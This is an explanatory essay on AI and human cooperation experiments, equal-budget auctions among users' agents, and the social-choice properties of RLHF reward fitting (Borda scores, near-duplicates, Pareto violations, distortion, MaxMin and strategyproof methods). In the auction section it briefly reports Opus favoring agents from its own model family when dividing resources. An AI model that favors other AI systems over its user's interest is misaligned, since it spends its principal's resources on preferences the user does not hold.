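AI can affect cooperation even among people who don't use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran a public goods game with groups of four volunteers from the University of Bonn's pool. Each person had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 and raised the group's total by 0.6.

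The researchers forbade two sets of about 80 people to use AI. People who knew the ban covered everyone gave 9.53 tokens on average. Those who knew some group members might be using AI gave 7.39, or 22% less. If all four members of a group gave 7.39 tokens instead of 9.53, the group's total payoff would be about 5% lower. The difference in giving is barely statistically significant, so its exact size is uncertain.

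A second game rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4 with AI. The researchers had expected AI to help, because advice to maximise one's payoff might lead everybody to the best equilibrium. Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

Their suspicion was reasonable for some systems. When the researchers asked for advice on the public goods game 100 times, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in groups that mix people and AI depends on members' behaviour rather than their identity. This could be consistent with the Bonn results if people rely on labels mainly before they have seen anyone act, since the Bonn volunteers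 played each game only once.

### Equal budgets for users' agents

If agents' own habits of sharing are unreliable, a designer can try to build fairness into the rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents then use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to data or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted an auction to pass an "envy test", which it passes if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

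Suppose agents A and B share one hour of computing time today and another tomorrow. If A's user cares most about today and B's about tomorrow, each agent can spend its whole budget on the hour its user prefers, and neither would want to swap. An agent can also yield in return for payment. In the paper's example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and the one that yields receives currency to spend on something its user cares about more.

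The designer doesn't have to compare the users' utilities, because a bid shows only how a user ranks one use of a limited budget against another. Without that comparison, however, equal budgets need not produce equal benefits. When a single hour is for sale, they lead to an even split, which gives A four times B's utility. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy. They cite early evidence that better AI negotiators get better deals for their users.

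The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one, so it would need some other way to count their interests. And if agents trade very fast in markets connected to the ordinary economy, a crash in those markets could spread to it. Automated trading is thought to have caused the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares in a similar way. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest partly separating the agents' currency from ordinary money, but more separation would make the currency less useful to the people it is meant to serve.

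Even a well-designed auction assumes that each agent bids in its user's interest. When Opus divided resources among labeled agents, it favored those from its own model family. An agent that did the same in an auction would be spending its user's budget on a preference the user may not have.

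## Combining people's preferences when training language models

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly by training it on people's judgments of its responses. Those people often disagree, so the training has to combine their preferences, usually without anyone explicitly choosing a welfare function.

### From judgments to rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a number r. They usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which response y beats response z with probability

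σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's has a 73% chance. The rewards are fitted to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards, while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(s·r), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

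If annotators shared the same tastes and differed only through occasional slips, more data would bring the fitted rewards closer to the true ones. When annotators really disagree, no single set of true rewards exists, but the fitting still combines their conflicting preferences into one number per response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats the fitting as a voting rule.

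### The voting rule inside the reward model

The rule is the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another randomly chosen response. If each response can have any reward, and there is enough data to know the share of people P(y ≻ z) who prefer y to z for every pair, then the fitted rewards rank responses in order of their Borda scores.

To prove this, note that the fit minimises the average of −P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs. If we raise r(y) slightly, this loss changes in proportion to the average, over rivals z, of

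σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z).

At the minimum this average is zero, so y's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same pool of rivals. The response with the higher Borda score therefore has the higher reward.

Suppose 55 people rank three responses a, b, c and 45 rank them b, c, a. The table shows the share of people who prefer each response to each rival:

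| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| **b** | 0.45 | – | 1 | 1.45 |
| **c** | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

Response b gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers a to each of the other responses. The fitted rewards are about 0.53 for b, 0 for a and −0.99 for c, so the reward model predicts that b is preferred to a 63% of the time, while the true figure is 45%. Training with s = 1 multiplies the probability of b relative to a by about 1.7, and training with s = 10 multiplies it by about 200.

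Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the judgments on each pair of responses with the majority's verdict. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which puts response a first. Replacing the judgments can therefore change which response wins, even though it looks like data cleaning.

Neither answer is plainly right, because the rankings don't tell us how much people care. Here are two sets of utilities that both fit them:

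| Utilities of a, b, c for the 55 | Utilities of a, b, c for the 45 | Average for a | Average for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.945 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.505 |

The 55 would lose little by accepting b in the first case, and the 45 would lose little by accepting a in the second. The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable. This is attractive when the alternative is divisive, but critics object that it favours bland responses.

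### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the sample also contains eight paraphrases of b, and people are evenly split between any two versions. Each version of b now scores 0.45 + 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.45, while a scores 10 × 0.55 = 5.50. Response a now gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. If the three answers cover equally large regions, the nine versions of b share a third of the weight, and b wins again. In a test with language models as annotators, near-duplicates changed the weighted rewards much less than the standard ones. But somebody has to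 decide how to measure similarity, and a measure based on wording would treat two medical answers as near-duplicates even if they differ by a "not" that reverses the meaning.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing one reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, proved that when rewards are a weighted sum of features, such a model can violate the Pareto condition by ranking one response above another that everyone prefers.

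Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the original example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Suppose responses have two features, p and q. A majority wants p + q to be high and a minority wants p to be low, so they rank responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. If the reward is a weighted sum of p and q, the best fit to these rankings depends only on p. Now add a near-copy of each response, so close that the fit hardly changes. The copy of (0, 0) has slightly less p and gains twice as much q as it loses in p. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but its reward is lower because it has less p.

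A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They restore the Pareto condition for weighted sums by changing the data instead of the model. If the differences between the compared responses' feature vectors cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the data.

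This is because, with such data and for rewards of a given overall size, symmetry makes each annotator's contribution to the loss depend only on the angle between the reward's direction and the annotator's own. If the reward contradicted a unanimous preference, turning it towards that preference would bring its direction closer to every annotator's and lower the loss, so it could not have been the best fit.

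The proof of this guarantee assumes that the comparisons cover all directions perfectly evenly. Developers can rescale the lengths, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to cover all directions. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the reward should always follow such a majority, since it would then have to jump from one group's ideal to the other's as a group grew from 49% to 51%.

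*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a new algorithm for learning weighted sums, which violated the Pareto condition and majority preferences less often than the standard fit. The algorithm still needs to be made more efficient for large sets of responses.

People's preferences can conflict in ways that no reward model can fit exactly. In the earlier majority cycle, each proposal beat the next by two to one. To match these shares, each reward would have to exceed the next by log 2, or about 0.69, around the whole cycle, which is impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that richer features can expose more such cycles by separating responses that a cruder model would treat as identical. In their experiments, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

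### How much welfare comparisons can hide

Even a perfect voting rule would lack information about how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the resulting loss with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility the training method achieves. The best possible distortion is 1.

In this model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 10, a person picks the response they prefer 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 1.

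These mistakes are useful because they reveal how strong people's preferences are. In the first row of the utility table, the 55 would choose a over b only 73% of the time, so a would win 40% of all comparisons with b. In the second row, a would win 60%. The comparisons now favour the better response in both cases.

But a very strong preference produces hardly more wins than a fairly strong one, so some information is still lost. Suppose 10% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 90% value it at 0 and the others at 0.022. With β = 10, every comparison is 50–50, even though the special response has an average utility of 0.1 and the others about 0.02. If there are many responses and each person judges one pair, no method can find the special one except by luck. The method will usually pick a response with a fifth of the possible welfare, a distortion of about 5.

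Gölz and colleagues proved these limits for large β and unlimited data:

| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard RLHF** | between about β and a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit at all |
| **Nash learning from human feedback** | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| **Any method, one comparison per person** | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

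The limits for standard RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The case with no limit arises when developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently.

An example shows how limiting drift can make standard training so much worse. Let β be 10. Most people value response e at 1, f at 0.1 and g at 0, but one person in 5,000 values g at 1 and both e and f at 0. The original model almost never produces e, and the limit prevents training from changing that, so training can only choose between f and g. Suppose nearly all the data on f and g comes from comparisons with e. Then g beats e about 2.5 times in 10,000, and f beats e only 2.2 times. The fitted reward is therefore higher for g, although f's average utility is 500 times g's.

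Nash learning avoids this by not using a reward model. It searches for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy. Such a policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and are scored by how often people prefer its responses. If people always chose the response they preferred, the policy would pick response a in the example with 55 and 45 people, and would choose at random among the three responses in the majority cycle.

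The proof of its guarantee is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Let u be a person's utility for the Nash policy's response, and v their utility for the response of the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. So a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest possible average. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which is about 5 when β is 10 and 1.08 when β is 1.

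These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning does better on ordinary data. Its guarantee also covers only average utility. A designer who cares about equality needs more information, because one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, which would let a designer use any welfare function.

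### Protecting the smallest groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an egalitarian alternative. They first proved a limit on what a single reward can do for a group that makes up a share η of the population. The distance between the fitted reward's parameters and the group's own is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D is a limit on the size of the features. The gap is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. In an experiment with film reviews, a majority of simulated annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A model trained on one reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored the request for brevity.

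One method sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward function for each, and trains the model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, it did better than training on a single reward function.

The theorem, described as an impossibility result, compares a shared model with each group's own ideal. When groups want incompatible things, no shared model can give all of them their ideal, whatever welfare function it uses. The theorem therefore doesn't show that maximin is the best compromise. Maximin also needs utility levels that can be compared across groups, which the Bradley-Terry formula can't supply because it uses only the differences between rewards.

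Later researchers kept the separate rewards but used them differently. Some showed users several responses that reflected different views, and others chose at random among models trained for different groups. Halpern and colleagues fitted a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's, without sorting people into groups.

### Annotators who misreport

Separate rewards also make it easier to see who gains by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that annotators can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises the sum of rewards. With the second method, a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all welfare by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

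Making honesty each annotator's best strategy can also reduce average welfare. With k annotators, any method that does so achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten annotators.

The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A truthful method must either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed responses. Suppose the method follows one of ten annotators. That annotator values response x at 1 and y at 0.99, while the other nine value x at 0 and y at 1. The method picks x, which has an average value of 0.1, although y's average is almost 1. If the method instead chooses between two fixed responses, both might be worthless to everybody.

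Picking one of the k annotators at random doesn't remove the problem, since each might favour a response that is worthless to the others. It does reach the limit of 1/k when utilities are never negative, because each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also found a way to avoid the limit under stronger assumptions. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median across annotators, and accounts for uncertainty by using low estimates of welfare. An annotator who exaggerates can move the median only by a limited amount. The method works only if the model can adjust each feature's average independently, which is doubtful for features such as detail and brevity.

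The method is only approximately truthful, but the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator judges more pairs. The loss of welfare shrinks as the number of annotators grows, provided the pairs per annotator grow faster than the square of the number of annotators. Going from 10 annotators to 100 could therefore require each to judge more than 100 times as many pairs.

### If people agree, or each user gets a different model

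One reply to these results is that annotators mostly agree. If they all rank the responses the same way, the Borda count, majority voting and Nash learning pick the same winner. Halpern and colleagues accept that reward models have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But with only one label per comparison, the recorded majority is just that evaluator's choice. Annotators who agree about which summary is clearer may also disagree about political or religious questions.

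A stronger reply is that people who disagree don't need to share a model. In the example with 55 and 45 people, a system that knows which group each person belongs to can give *a* to the first group and *b* to the second, so everyone gets their favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version of Nash learning that does this for groups named in advance, even if they overlap. It needs only one comparison per person, and with enough data it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion of about β/2 for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

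Halpern and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method needs more data when the smallest group is a smaller share of the population, and it helps only if group membership predicts what people want. They also warn that adapting to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

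Adapting to each person works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. It doesn't work for deciding who should get a kidney, or how A and B should divide an hour of computing time. An assistant could tell A's owner that A should have the whole hour and tell B's owner that B should, but the computer can follow only one of these plans. Adapting to the user also can't settle whether to help with something that would harm a third person, whose preferences the system may never have collected.

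Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study decisions of this kind. They assume everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and summarise a model by its average effect on each feature. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of these effects, so a designer can maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Maximin is a special case. They applied the method to people's preferences about kidney allocation and food distribution, among other things. The designer still has to choose the limits, put people's utilities on a common scale and decide whose preferences to include.
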